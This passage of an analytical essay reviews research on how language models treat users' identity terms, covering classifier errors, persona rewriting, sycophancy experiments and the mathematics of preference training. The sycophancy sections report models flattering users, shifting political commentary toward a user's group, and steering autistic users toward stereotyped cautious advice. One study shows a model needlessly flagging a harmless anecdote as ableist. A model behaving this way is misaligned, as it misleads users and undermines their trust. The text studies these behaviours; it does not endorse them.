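Those sentences come from *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences and their surrounding text. Three trained annotators judged each sentence, and their agreement was low, at 0.25 on Fleiss's kappa, which has a similar scale to alpha. The researchers therefore examined sentences where the annotators were unanimous but the models disagreed with them. Llama 3 had called 42 of these ableist when no annotator had, and 29 of the 42 came from discussions among autistic people. One of the 29 described an organisation's view that being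 autistic is horrible, which the writer was rejecting. Because the researchers picked out disagreements, these counts don't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

The team also varied the wording of the question, asking whether a sentence was ableist toward "people with autism" (person-first) or "autistic people" (identity-first). Without worked examples, this choice had little effect on the four models' judgments, and their F1 scores differed by at most 0.04 between the two versions. Asking whether the sentence was "anti-autistic" made a larger difference, raising Gemma 2's score from 0.19 with "autistic people" to 0.33. The test didn't cover how the models would respond to a user who chose person-first or identity-first wording.

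### Rewriting in an "autistic" voice

A model can recognise that a text is harmless and still change its character when editing it. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, published in May 2026 by a team including several of the same researchers, tested this with 2,120 of the Reddit sentences. Models rewrote each sentence twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person talking to other neurotypical people. They were told to keep the meaning and adapt the voice. After removing failed outputs, the team compared 13,274 pairs from seven models.

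The neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original words. The average difference was tiny, 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, but statistically very clear because there were so many pairs. The two versions were equally close to the original in meaning, and both were more positive in tone, by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. If this shift in tone holds up, it matters more to users than the difference between the personas, because an angry post about a doctor would come back milder whichever persona the user asked for.

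The researchers also report that most models produced "near-identical outputs" for the two personas, citing an average similarity in meaning of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is surprisingly low for near-identical texts, especially since both versions started from the same sentence. Mistral NeMo's results are hard to reconcile with each other. It supposedly gave coherent paraphrases for the neurotypical persona and only the empty heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic one, yet the two sets of outputs had a similarity of 0.859.

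The prompt probably caused some of these problems. It asked the models to explain their reasoning and save the results in an Excel file, which a model that only produces text can't do. Several models filled their answers with headings and remarks about the task, and "file" and "excel" were among the words they added. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of this instruction from those of training. These additions could also explain part of the change in tone, since a neutral heading in place of an angry sentence would register as more positive.

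The paper nevertheless attributes the failures to alignment training, which covers preference and safety training, because the kinds of failure varied with how developers had trained the models and not with the models' size. But each kind appeared mainly in one or two models, and those models also differed in their original training data, design and settings. With so few cases, almost any difference between the developers could produce the same pattern.

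The explanation could still be right, because preference training rewards some styles over others and people who judge answers may well prefer a calm, conventional tone. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after alignment training, with the same prompt and no request for a spreadsheet. Blevins and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they measured how far models adopt a partner's words. The seven models in this study were also small open ones, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and small models often mishandle complicated instructions. The study gives little reason to expect that a leading assistant would return an empty heading when an autistic user asked it to edit a post.

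In a smaller part of the study, the researchers compared the models' reasoning with that of two autistic annotators on 15 sentences. In one sentence, the writer laughs about a mother who keeps denying that the writer is autistic. The annotators read it as a family anecdote, but DeepSeek-R1 called it ableist because it mentioned the mother's denial. A user who told a chatbot that story would probably not want a warning in reply.

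### Rules based on what a community accepts

A developer might tell its model to use a reclaimed term only in ways that the community accepts. Someone then has to ask members of the community, and the answer may depend on which members they ask. If 60% of a group accepts a particular use of a word, a randomly chosen panel of five would approve it by majority about 68% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts about 43% of the time. A model trained on one panel's majority vote would learn a firm rule that another panel might well have reversed.

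Detailed instructions can make annotators agree more without showing what the community thinks. Dorn's annotators agreed on 83% of sentences when they assumed the writer was an insider, but they worked from a long definition that already excused insiders from most kinds of harm. The researchers also removed 88 sentences on which two annotators had given opposite answers. Chance and colleagues chose not to train their annotators, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. A developer that gave its raters a definition like Dorn's would get more consistent labels, but those labels would partly reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the definition.

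Members of a group can disagree about posts and still largely agree about a term, and Pew's results on "Latinx" showed that kind of agreement. Developers could record the share of people who accept each use instead of only the majority's verdict. When writing about a group, a model could then avoid a term that 90% of its members reject, and it could leave a user's wording alone when opinion is evenly split.

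The annotators behind these percentages were mostly guessing what strangers had meant in a line or two of text, and they would have disagreed less if they could have asked the writers. Jo has told the model what she means, so a panel's vote against "dyke" would be a poor reason to remove it from her bio.

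## Experiments that separate adopting a term from agreeing with the user

Critics of mirroring worry that a model that accepts a user's word for herself, as when it writes "dyke" in Jo's bio, might also accept opinions associated with that word. Many people who write "autistic person", for example, see autism as a difference and not an illness. A model may therefore associate the term with their other opinions, such as distrust of therapies that train autistic children to behave more conventionally. If a user writes "I'm an autistic person" and asks whether such a therapy works, she might get a more sceptical answer than someone who writes "I'm a person with autism", even though the evidence is the same for both.

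A model can adopt a user's term without changing its claims about the substance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) supports this distinction. It treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (roughly, fitting in with the user) and epistemic integrity (roughly, keeping claims tied to evidence). On that view, using someone's word is ordinary social alignment, and it becomes sycophancy only if the model also departs from the evidence. Whether models keep the two separate in practice is an empirical question.

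### What researchers count as sycophancy

Researchers apply the word "sycophancy" to several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with users' false claims, endorsing what they did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and not challenging how they frame a situation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) from perspective sycophancy (excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint). A model that explains a new tax to a conservative user entirely in conservative terms shows perspective sycophancy, even if it never tells her she is right.

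Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, use four measures from the ELEPHANT benchmark: validation (affirming the user's perspective or behaviour), indirectness (softening criticism), framing (accepting the user's description of a situation) and moral sycophancy (siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking). Framing is the most relevant to contested terms, because a word such as "addict" can describe a situation as well as a person. A good score on one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence of a good score on the others. Klem and Peters note that a benchmark of factual agreement ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least.

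Because agreement is often correct, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. This definition suits contested terms best because a model that respects a user's preference for "autistic" has done nothing wrong.

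It is still difficult to tell when agreement about a term has gone too far. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) observes that sycophancy is "hard to measure when there is no right answer to violate", and offers a rating scale for such cases. Of the scale's three components, raters liked excitement but did not like obsequiousness. A user who enjoys a warm reply in her own vocabulary may therefore be a poor judge of whether the model has also changed its advice to please her.

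### Political identity and political opinion

The experiment that most directly separates who users are from what they think is about politics. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items about 450 policy disputes and asked for commentary. Each item came in four versions, with a profile of the user's political group, with an opinion in the user's voice, with both, or with neither. The groups came from a Pew Research Center typology and had names such as "Outsider Left" and "Committed Conservatives". Three models, two of which were also among those tested, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then calculated:

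shift = score with the added information − score without it

All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The researchers compared models by measuring the gap between how far right and how far left each kind of information could shift a model's replies.

| Model | Gap from group profiles | Gap from stated opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
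| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The negative figure means that Kimi moved against the opinions users stated. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to group profiles tended to respond least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Thirteen models are too few to trust the exact ranking, but a developer that tested Kimi only with stated opinions would have concluded that it resisted sycophancy and missed how strongly it reacted to identity.

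Giving a model both kinds of information shifted its answers less than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, models sometimes followed the group label in the profile over the user's own argument. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B, for example, moved nearly seven points to the right for a "Committed Conservative" who had just argued for the left-leaning side.

Shifts caused by a profile may also be harder to notice. When the model knew nothing about the user, the judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one. That rose to 38% after the user stated an opinion but only to 30% after a profile, so more of the replies slanted by a profile still looked balanced.

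Fu and colleagues told the models not to mention the user's persona or social category, so the models changed their position without repeating any label. Stopping a model from repeating users' terms would not have prevented this change, because the model would still have read them.

The results probably overstate the effect a word like "autistic" would have. Each profile was a paragraph about a group's demographics and politics, and one described its members as Republican-aligned. That is closer to telling a model how someone votes than to telling it that she is autistic. The experiment also never used two different terms for the same group. When people rated 100 of the replies, their scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with the judges' average.

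### What changes when a user discloses an identity

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* found almost the reverse. The model talked a lot about identity but changed its practical advice little. In March 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.3 50 real counselling questions in three versions, with the user described as LGBTQIA+, described as straight, or not disclosing an identity, and ran each version three times. The replies mentioned the user's identity for 39 of the 50 questions when the user was LGBTQIA+ and for 2 when the user was straight. The recommendations were broadly similar across all three versions. So a model can take up a user's identity without rewriting its advice, which is a premise of the reply to the critics.

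Some of the added remarks were still unhelpful. A gay man asked why he could no longer laugh and was told that many gay men use humour as a social shield. Another, who was depressed because of chronic pain, was told not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man". When a lesbian asked how to help her severely depressed daughter, all three replies comforted her but offered practical strategies only if she asked again. This did not happen when the same question was asked without the word "lesbian".

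In these replies, the model made assumptions about the users, who had expressed no view about being gay for it to agree with. The replies were therefore not sycophantic in the usual sense, and training a model only to disagree more often would not stop it from making such assumptions.

The researchers counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three runs, which makes it look more common than it would be in a single conversation. The disclosures were also worded differently. In the published example, one version opens with "I identify as straight" and the other with "I am a lesbian". Few people start a question about loneliness by saying that they identify as straight, so the model may have been reacting partly to the phrasing.

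*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* found that disclosing autism changed the advice models gave. The researchers collected 345,000 answers from six models to two-option dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. When the user disclosed autism, the models were on average about 2.4 times as likely to recommend turning down an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 74.4% of its answers, up from 15.5% when the prompt did not mention autism. Most of the models also became more likely to recommend staying home from a date or choosing a familiar film over a new one.

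The researchers attribute part of this to sycophancy, because the models seemed to offer what an autistic person would supposedly want to hear. If so, the models were agreeing with a stereotype, since the user had not asked for cautious advice. Some autistic users may welcome the caution, so the change is not always a mistake. The six models, all now old, also had to choose one option, whereas a chatbot could have set out the case for each.

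This study nearly tested the effect of the term. Its prompts used five phrasings of "I am autistic", based on guidance from autism and speech therapy organisations, but the researchers pooled the results across phrasings. Each model gave 240 answers to each phrasing for each type of dilemma, enough to detect a difference of roughly 13 percentage points between two phrasings. Anyone with the original data could therefore check whether the phrasing affected the advice, without running the models again.

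### Profiles, memory and apps

Many products give a model far more than one sentence about the user. To see what difference this makes, Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not hint that the person was at fault.

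With no information about the user, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's were sycophantic. Adding a memory profile, a summary drawn from a student's chats, raised these rates by an estimated 45 and 33 percentage points. Adding the full chat history instead raised them by only 12 and 2 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the history. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so a longer prompt alone can increase sycophancy.

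Perspective sycophancy, by contrast, did not change significantly on average when the models were given the students' chat history. The students rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views, and the match was closer when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly. A model needs some idea of a user's views before it can mirror them, and a contested term may give it one, though that idea may be wrong.

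Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile has to match the user to increase a model's inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional person, and tested 14 models with that person's profile, with someone else's, or with none. The wrong profile made little difference, but the matching one raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

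This suggests that personal information has the most influence when it is relevant to the question. If the same is true of identity terms, "autistic" should affect an answer about therapy more than one about a parking fine. The profile added only 3.9 points when a long run of science and coding questions separated it from the message, so a term in the current message may have more influence than one from much earlier. But each profile contained many details about a person, so we can't tell from the study how much any single identity term contributed.

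Test results can also depend on how researchers access the model. Fu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues used programming interfaces, which let software send requests directly, whereas most people use an app. Klem and Peters sent the same accounts of personal conflicts to four models both ways. The table combines their four measures.

| Model | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the programming interface |
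|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

On framing alone, ChatGPT accepted the user's description about 30 percentage points more often in the app than through the programming interface, while Gemini did so 4.5 points less often. DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same conflict in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface but in only 43.0% in the app. An app may add its own instructions, safety filters or memory, and the study could not isolate which of these caused the differences. A company therefore has to test its app directly to know how it treats users' terms.

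### A test with two scores

None of these studies compares two terms for the same identity. The missing experiment on mirroring would make that comparison and could also score the advice. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* is a partial precedent because it scored rewritten sentences separately for wording and meaning.

Suppose an American employee asks, "My company is moving me to an open-plan office. Can I insist on a quiet desk?" Researchers could send this question to a model 200 times with "I'm an autistic person" in front of it, 200 times with "I'm a person with autism", and 200 times with no label. Mirroring would again be the difference in identity-first wording between the first two versions. The second score would be:

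change in advice = share making a particular recommendation after "autistic person" − share making it after "person with autism"

An employment lawyer would list the possible recommendations in advance. Software would replace every label in the replies with the same blank before grading, so graders could not tell which term the user had chosen. The results might look like these invented figures.

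| Share of replies | "Autistic person" | "Person with autism" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use identity-first wording | 90% | 15% | 0% |
| Mention a possible legal right to a quiet desk | 94% | 93% | 40% |
| Suggest working from home instead | 35% | 20% | 8% |

This model mirrors strongly, with a difference of 75 percentage points between the two terms. Its legal advice is almost the same for both, as defenders of mirroring would hope. The increase from 40% without a label is appropriate because the Americans with Disabilities Act can require an employer to accommodate a disabled worker. A model that ignored the disclosure to avoid stereotyping would have left out information the user needed.

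The 15-point difference in suggestions to work from home is a problem because the user's situation is the same whichever term she chooses. This is the kind of drift that critics fear, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large in samples of this size. The rise from 8% to 20% is a separate effect of mentioning autism at all. It might reflect a sensible guess about noise or the same push towards staying home that appeared in the dilemmas about parties and dates.

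With 200 replies per version, a measured difference of one point is compatible with a true difference of almost six. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a change in advice would matter, and collect enough replies to rule out a change that large. Some of the questions should be about therapy, where the two terms are more likely to suggest different opinions.

Even a clear change in advice would not show that mirroring caused it, because the model might be reacting to reading the user's term rather than to repeating it. Researchers could check by repeating the test while telling the model to write "person with autism" to everyone. If users who had written "autistic person" still got more suggestions to work from home, replacing their term would have annoyed them without making the advice more consistent. If the difference disappeared, critics would have a good argument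 against mirroring. The political experiment makes the first result more likely, since its models shifted without naming anyone's identity.

### When the term makes a factual claim

The test assumes that both versions describe the same facts, but a term can assert something that may be false. Suppose the employee calls herself autistic because she recognised herself in a book, and she has never been assessed. The answer about the desk hardly changes. She can still ask for the desk, and the model should mention that her employer may want medical documentation. This is useful to employees with a diagnosis too, so the model can say it to everyone without asking anyone to prove that they are autistic.

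Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a useful distinction between unverifiable claims, which report personal experiences that nobody else can establish, and unsupported claims, which are factual claims without adequate evidence. "Noise exhausts me" is unverifiable, and the model has no reason to dispute it. "I would meet the criteria for autism" is a factual claim that an assessment could support or undermine. "I'm autistic" can mean either of these or express an identity, and the model usually doesn't need to work out which.

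A test of how models respond to self-diagnosis would have to penalise needless doubt as well as needless agreement. Bhattacharjee's scoring treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake, but doesn't count it towards the model's rate of inappropriate agreement. A model that demanded a diagnostic report from every autistic user could therefore get an excellent score on that measure.

Sometimes the missing fact is urgent. A user who felt better after giving up bread might call herself a coeliac and ask for a month of gluten-free menus before her blood test. The test can miss coeliac disease in people who have stopped eating gluten, so following the menus could lead to a false negative. The model should tell her this and suggest that she speak to her doctor before changing her diet any further. It can still call her a coeliac, because the danger comes from treating the word as a test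 result.

The hardest terms to handle are those that include a disputed explanation. Someone who says "I'm electrosensitive" is reporting symptoms, such as headaches, and blaming them on electromagnetic fields. The headaches may be severe, but in blinded experiments, people who describe themselves this way have generally reacted as much to fake signals as to real ones. A model that replies "as an electrosensitive person, you should move your router" is using the user's term and also agreeing with her about the cause.

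Models have good reason to treat "electrosensitive" differently from "autistic". Writing "your headaches" instead of "your electrosensitivity" avoids asserting a cause that the evidence contradicts, whereas changing "autistic" to "with autism" removes nothing false. The model can still use "electrosensitive" in the user's letter to her landlord, where readers will take the claim as hers. If she asks whether the router is causing her headaches, the model should tell her what the experiments found and suggest other causes that a doctor could check.

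## Analyses of how preference data favours one convention

A model that answers "I'm autistic" with a remark about "people with autism" may have learned the phrase in preference training. Even if only a modest majority of judges prefer a phrase, the mathematics of that training can lead the model to use it almost every time. The evidence that this happens with identity terms is mostly indirect, because researchers have studied reward models mainly with dialects, group names and formatting.

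### From paired answers to a fixed habit

Preference training starts with a prompt and two answers. Suppose the prompt is a request for a leaflet about autism at work. The answers are identical except that one uses "autistic employees" and the other "employees with autism", and 70% of raters choose the first.

The developer then trains a reward model to predict such choices. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard method, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each answer a score and assumes that only the difference between the scores matters:

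chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. It equals 50% when the scores are the same and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A 70% chance corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. At this stage, anyone who knows the gap can still work out that a minority of 30% of raters chose the other answer.

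The loss can come in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If that were the only aim, the best strategy would be to give the higher-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that a majority of 51% to 49% would be enough for this. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

quantity to maximise = average score − β × distance from the starting model

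The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Some papers write β as multiplying the score, so a large β there means what a small β means here. With only two wordings, the formula becomes:

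odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ β)

The raters' odds in the example are 7 to 3. The table shows how often the model would write "autistic employees" after training, first if it used the two forms equally before training and then if it used "autistic employees" only 20% of the time.

| β | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 58% |
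| 0.25 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.9% |

Only the top left figure matches the raters' preferences. To its right, the model uses the majority's form just 37% of the time because it retains much of its earlier usage. Further down, the minority's form almost disappears. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can occur even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

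The bottom row uses a common setting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) sets β to 0.1 for DPO, as the method's inventors recommend. Real models may shift less than the table suggests, because developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. The model then ends up somewhere between its original behaviour and the exaggerated majority, and would match the raters' split only by luck.

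### When the wording is a passenger

The example assumes that the two answers differ only in the term. Suppose instead that raters judge only clarity, but clearer answers more often say "with autism", so answers with that phrase win 60% of their comparisons with answers that say "autistic". Scoring the phrase would not improve the predictions of a reward model that measured clarity as well as the raters do. A reward model that measured clarity less well could improve its predictions by using the phrase as a sign of clarity. If it attributed the whole 60% win rate to the phrase, training with β at 0.25 would take a model from using each term half the time to using "with autism" about 84% of the time.

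In an experiment reported in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding a small number of pairs that favoured lists or bold type to the training data, equal to 1.4% of the original data or less, made reward models favour these formats. Training with those reward models then made the language model use the formats more. The reward model trained without the extra pairs also contributed to the increase, so removing one-sided examples may not be enough to prevent a habit. Identity terms appear in far fewer answers than lists do, and it is unclear how many one-sided pairs would have the same effect on them.

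Raters may also choose the familiar phrase without noticing. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that the model already gave a high probability before fine-tuning, even when both answers are equally correct. If "people with epilepsy" is more common in print than "epileptic people", the model could start out favouring it, and raters could then strengthen that tendency by choosing the more familiar wording. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove this bias.

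Using one score for everybody also hides how raters disagree. A 70% majority for "autistic employees" could mean that seven raters in ten always want that term, or that every rater slightly prefers it and chooses it seven times in ten. The score gap is 0.85 in both cases. In the first, three people in ten will consistently dislike what the model learns, while in the second hardly anyone will mind.

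### When the user's own words change the result

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so its scores can depend on what the user has written. Suppose 90% of raters choose the identity-first answer when the prompt contains "I'm autistic", and 80% choose the person-first answer when it contains "I'm a person with autism". The reward model can learn to score "autistic" 2.2 higher than the person-first form after the first sentence and 1.4 lower after the second. With β at 0.25, a language model that initially used both forms equally often would then use the same form as the user more than 99% of the time in both cases. Training thus exaggerates the raters' majority preference, which makes the model match the user's term more reliably when she has stated one, although the same effect suppresses the minority preference when she hasn't.

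Learning to match a user's own term depends on raters rewarding the match. If the developer instructs raters to prefer person-first wording, most may choose "with autism" even after a user writes "I'm autistic", and training will teach the model to replace the user's word. The preference data must also include enough prompts in which people describe themselves, and the reward model must use that part of the prompt. If a user asks for a leaflet without mentioning an identity, the reward model has no term to match, so she will get the form that raters preferred on average.

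### Dialect in the question and in the answer

The closest published test of whether reward models favour answers that match the user's language is a study of dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 did worse in the dialect, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

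They then paired each dialect prompt with two versions of an answer, one in the dialect and one in mainstream English. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher on average (Cohen's d between 0.34 and 0.85). This advantage was usually only a little larger when the prompt was in mainstream English. The user's dialect therefore made little difference to which answer scored higher, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to reply to everyone in mainstream English.

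The translation probably accounts for part of this. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated similar machine-made texts about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given lower scores to awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts with human translations, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no clear preference. These texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so this comparison did not test how the reward models treat a reply to a dialect speaker.

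Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent penalty when the question was written in African American English. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard American English or African American English. On average, scores were higher with the standard version for algorithm problems and with the dialect version for logic and planning problems, with no significant difference for mathematics. All the effects were small (d ≤ 0.25).

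These results are compatible with those of Mire and colleagues, who changed the dialect of the answer, whereas Elle changed only the dialect of the question. Together, the results suggest that these reward models don't generally penalise a user for writing in the dialect but often penalise a model for replying in it, at least when the reply is a machine translation.

Both studies are only suggestive about self-descriptions. Dialect affects the grammar and spelling of a whole reply, while "autistic" is one word that the user has explicitly applied to herself. Users may also want different things in the two cases. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A rater who marks down an imitation of a user's dialect may be doing what the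 user would want, but this doesn't show that she would want the model to replace her word for herself.

### Low scores for the names of groups

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 such answers for models based on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma. One reward model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words about violence, but it also ranked "blacks" near the bottom. Another scored "homosexuals" lower than every other token except a fragment of computer code.

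Some of these words are not good examples of neutral group names. Many gay people dislike "homosexuals", and many Black people dislike "blacks" as a noun, so the low scores might reflect reasonable objections to the wording. The low score for "Black people" is harder to explain. On a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher, "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items. The reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

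Christian and colleagues suggest that the cause is harmlessness training, in which raters reject abusive answers. Abuse often names the group it targets, so a reward model might learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. They did not test this explanation, and developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check it easily. If they are right, a model would probably avoid the word "gay" when replying to a user who writes "I'm gay". The explanation does not account for a preference between two acceptable terms.

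A one-word answer to an odd question is also weak evidence about ordinary replies. In the same reward model, "pathologist" scored as badly as "blacks", so a low score does not necessarily reflect prejudice against the group a word names. Elle used the same method and found that words exclusive to the dialects, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on their own than words exclusive to standard English, although full problems in the dialect sometimes scored lower. A word's score in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to its effect in a sentence.

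Reward models may also inherit biases from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with the same preference data. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. Narrowing this difference substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs, and two reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000.

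The study tested words about values, so it does not show that "with autism" would persist in the same way. If it did, two companies could buy the same ratings and still end up with different default terms. A company that wanted to change its model's default would also have to check the reward model, because the old wording could persist there too.

### Preference training and transgender users

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects the way models write about transgender and nonbinary people. They gave models openings to continue, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and used a classifier to label each continuation as positive, neutral or negative about the person. They tested four models before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers), after DPO alone, and after both. The figures below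 are the percentage of negative continuations for transgender and nonbinary identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

| Model | Before either | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference training was not always the cause. DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues also count Llama 7B as a reduction, but its gap fell by only 0.2 points. In Llama 13B, DPO alone increased the gap, but when the model had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, most of the increase appeared after the fine-tuning. A developer that examined only its preference data could therefore miss the stage at which a problem began.

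The classifier's labels also need careful interpretation. In one example, a bigender character fears that her bosses will fire her if they find out about her gender. The classifier labelled this negative, though it expresses no contempt and describes something that happens to real people. It would still be bad if a model made every story about a bigender person a story about hardship.

A second test measures more directly what preference training rewards. The researchers treated a rise in a sentence's probability during DPO as a sign that the training favoured it. They took insulting sentences from a dataset built with LGBTQ+ people, such as one calling transgender people unfit for professional work, and made copies about people with binary identities. In seven of the eight DPO-trained models, training favoured the version about transgender or nonbinary people in significantly more than half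 of the pairs. The highest figure was 92%, for Llama 13B after both kinds of training.

The preference data may help explain this. In the three datasets used to train these models, a search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found 1,043, 250 and 12 examples. Many came from arguments on Reddit, for instance about transgender athletes, and others contained insults and were included to teach models to refuse. A model could learn from these examples how people argue about trans people, but probably not how to help a trans user with a passport form. Ovalle and colleagues did not separate the effect of this data from biases the models already had.

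None of these tests compares "transgender" with "transsexual" or checks whether a model keeps the word a user has chosen. They show that preference training can change how a model writes about a group, for better or worse, but not that it makes one self-description the default.

### The missing pairs

No published preference dataset seems to contain pairs of answers that differ only in person-first and identity-first wording, so the 70% majority in the leaflet example is invented. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* includes prompts that use both forms, but doesn't record which answers raters preferred. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a survey in which only 3 of 23 datasets for measuring bias in language models focused on disability.

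A developer could count how often each form appears in winning and losing answers in the records it already has, both when the user has chosen a form and when she has not. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno used this approach to trace one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

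The developer should also compare the model's wording before and after each training stage. One study cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some model families lose more variety during supervised fine-tuning, and that some models end up more varied than the human text they are meant to match. A habit of writing "with autism" could therefore begin at different stages in different models.

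### Training a model to match its raters

Xiao and colleagues propose a way to keep the raters' disagreement. They drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model and reward variety instead:

quantity to maximise = average score − average log-probability of the model's own answers

The second term rises when the model spreads its answers more widely. The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to e^score, as in the Bradley–Terry model of raters' choices. If 70% of raters prefer "autistic employees", the model writes it 70% of the time, regardless of how often it did so before. Because this formula would also give some probability to endless strings of nonsense, Xiao and colleagues apply it only to answers that resemble natural language.

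The method was tested on two small models, using a measure of mismatch between the language model and the reward model on which 0 is a perfect match. Compared with standard training, it reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%), so a good deal of mismatch remained. The tests did not involve identity terms.

Even a perfect match could be the wrong aim for a conversation with one person. Suppose users divide 70 to 30 as the raters did, and the model knows nothing about the user it is talking to. A model that always writes "autistic" will miss the preference of 30% of users. A model that writes it 70% of the time at random will miss 42%, because it sometimes gives the majority the minority's form as well as the reverse:

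0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

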